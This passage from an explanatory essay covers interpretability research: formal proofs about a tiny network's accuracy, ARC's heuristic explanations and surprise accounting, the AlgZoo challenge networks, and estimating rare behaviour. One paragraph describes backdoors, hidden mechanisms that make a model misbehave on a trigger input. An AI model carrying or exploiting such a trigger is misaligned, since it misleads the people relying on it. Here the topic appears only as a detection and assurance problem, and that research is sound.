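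The main obstacle was small errors without any evident pattern. The head's attention depends on the product of four tables of weights. Gross and colleagues could simplify each table with only a small error, but if those errors combined in the worst possible way, the total error would be orders of magnitude larger than it actually is, and the guarantee would be worthless. A proof would have to show why the errors don't combine that badly in practice, and Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason.

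The proof's guarantee of 95.3% accuracy also allows for errors on about 790,000 lists. Anyone can check those lists by running this network, but the same check isn't possible for a language model. Even a proof of very high average accuracy therefore wouldn't establish that a language model never does some particular thing.

### Assuming no structure until someone finds it

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded this work, doubts that such proofs will ever be practical for large networks. The reason given in ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* is that a lack of structure is hard to prove even in simple cases. For example, mathematicians expect a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros because they know of no pattern that would make zeros more or less common, but ARC considered a proof of this out of reach.

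ARC instead proposes heuristic explanations, which assume there is no structure beyond what somebody has pointed out. If someone later finds more structure, the conclusion changes. For the network that finds the largest number, ARC estimated the typical size of the errors rather than assuming the worst, and its estimate of the network's accuracy came much closer to the truth than the shorter proofs did.

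Treating the unexplained remainder as random is sensible when the errors are haphazard, but much riskier if the remainder contains a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that makes the model misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger. Somebody may have put the backdoor there on purpose, so treating it as random would be a mistake. ARC expects to have to build its explanations while a model is training, partly to account for backdoors.

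To measure how much an explanation explains, ARC uses surprise accounting, which adds two quantities in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The first counts the facts that had to turn out a certain way for the explanation to work. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is once we accept the explanation. They are closely related to the rule and the list of exceptions.

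ARC's example is a circuit of logic gates with eight inputs, each true or false. It outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations, although its gates look random. The circuit has two halves that use the same inputs, and a final gate joins them.

| What somebody has noticed | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106 | 107 |
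| The NOT gates in the two halves follow a matching pattern | 16 | 91 | 107 |
| Each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of its four possible pairs of inputs, which makes the result much less surprising. The last two patterns together mean that the two halves always give opposite answers, so one of them is always TRUE, and so is the output. The pattern of NOT gates barely lowered the total when someone first noticed it, but it was necessary for the complete explanation. A researcher who kept only discoveries that noticeably improved the score might have thrown it away.

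ARC also uses total surprise to decide when to accept a list of facts as an explanation. If a network has memorised some facts, listing them is good enough when no other explanation has a lower total surprise.

### Ten parameters, then 432

In January 2026, ARC released a collection of tiny trained networks as a challenge to other researchers. In *AlgZoo*, ARC counts a network as fully understood when the total surprise is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. The networks ARC has studied most are the ones that find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

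The smallest network compares two numbers, x and y. In a perfect version that ARC built by hand, its two neurons end up holding ReLU(y − x) and ReLU(x − y). The first is above zero when x is smaller, and the second is above zero when y is smaller. The trained version works in almost the same way and makes a mistake on about one in 13,000 pairs. ARC's explanation has a total surprise of about 40 bits, of which 22 come from checking that two pairs of coefficients match almost exactly and the rest come from simpler checks of signs and sizes.

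| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy | Does ARC understand it fully? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | Nearly 100% | Yes |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | No |

ARC worked out roughly what five of the largest network's 16 neurons do. One, for example, keeps track of the largest number before the latest one. Using the same idea, ARC built a readable network by hand with 22 neurons that is right 99% of the time, more often than the trained one. Most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network have too many connections for this kind of analysis. Readers who took up the challenge have since described more of what the neurons do, but in the accounts they posted, they had not yet used this to estimate the network's accuracy from its weights.

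ARC could not meet its standard for this network, whose weights fit on one sheet of paper, and a model with a trillion parameters is over two billion times as large. The comparison is a little unfair, because ARC's standard is far stricter than being able to answer most questions about a system. But if the aim is assurance, premise 3 requires something close to ARC's standard.

ARC now mostly asks whether an estimate based on a network's structure can be as accurate as random testing with the same amount of computation. Random testing is hard to beat for common behaviour. For example, 10,000 tests are enough to measure an accuracy of 95% to within about half a percentage point. But random testing is almost useless for very rare behaviour. A tester would need about three billion inputs to have a 95% chance of seeing something that happens on one input in a billion.

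Explanations could be most valuable for such rare cases. The talk *Low probability estimation* reports that methods using a network's internals were better than plain sampling at estimating how often rare outputs occur. ARC has since moved to simpler networks with random weights, where it hopes to show that an estimate based on structure can always do at least as well as sampling. Its larger plan is to use such explanations to detect and correct misaligned behaviour, which ARC's executive director describes as an ambitious bet in *returning to arc*. If the plan succeeds, researchers could estimate how likely a dangerous exception is without finding one first. They would still have only a probability, and it would assume that they had not missed any important structure.
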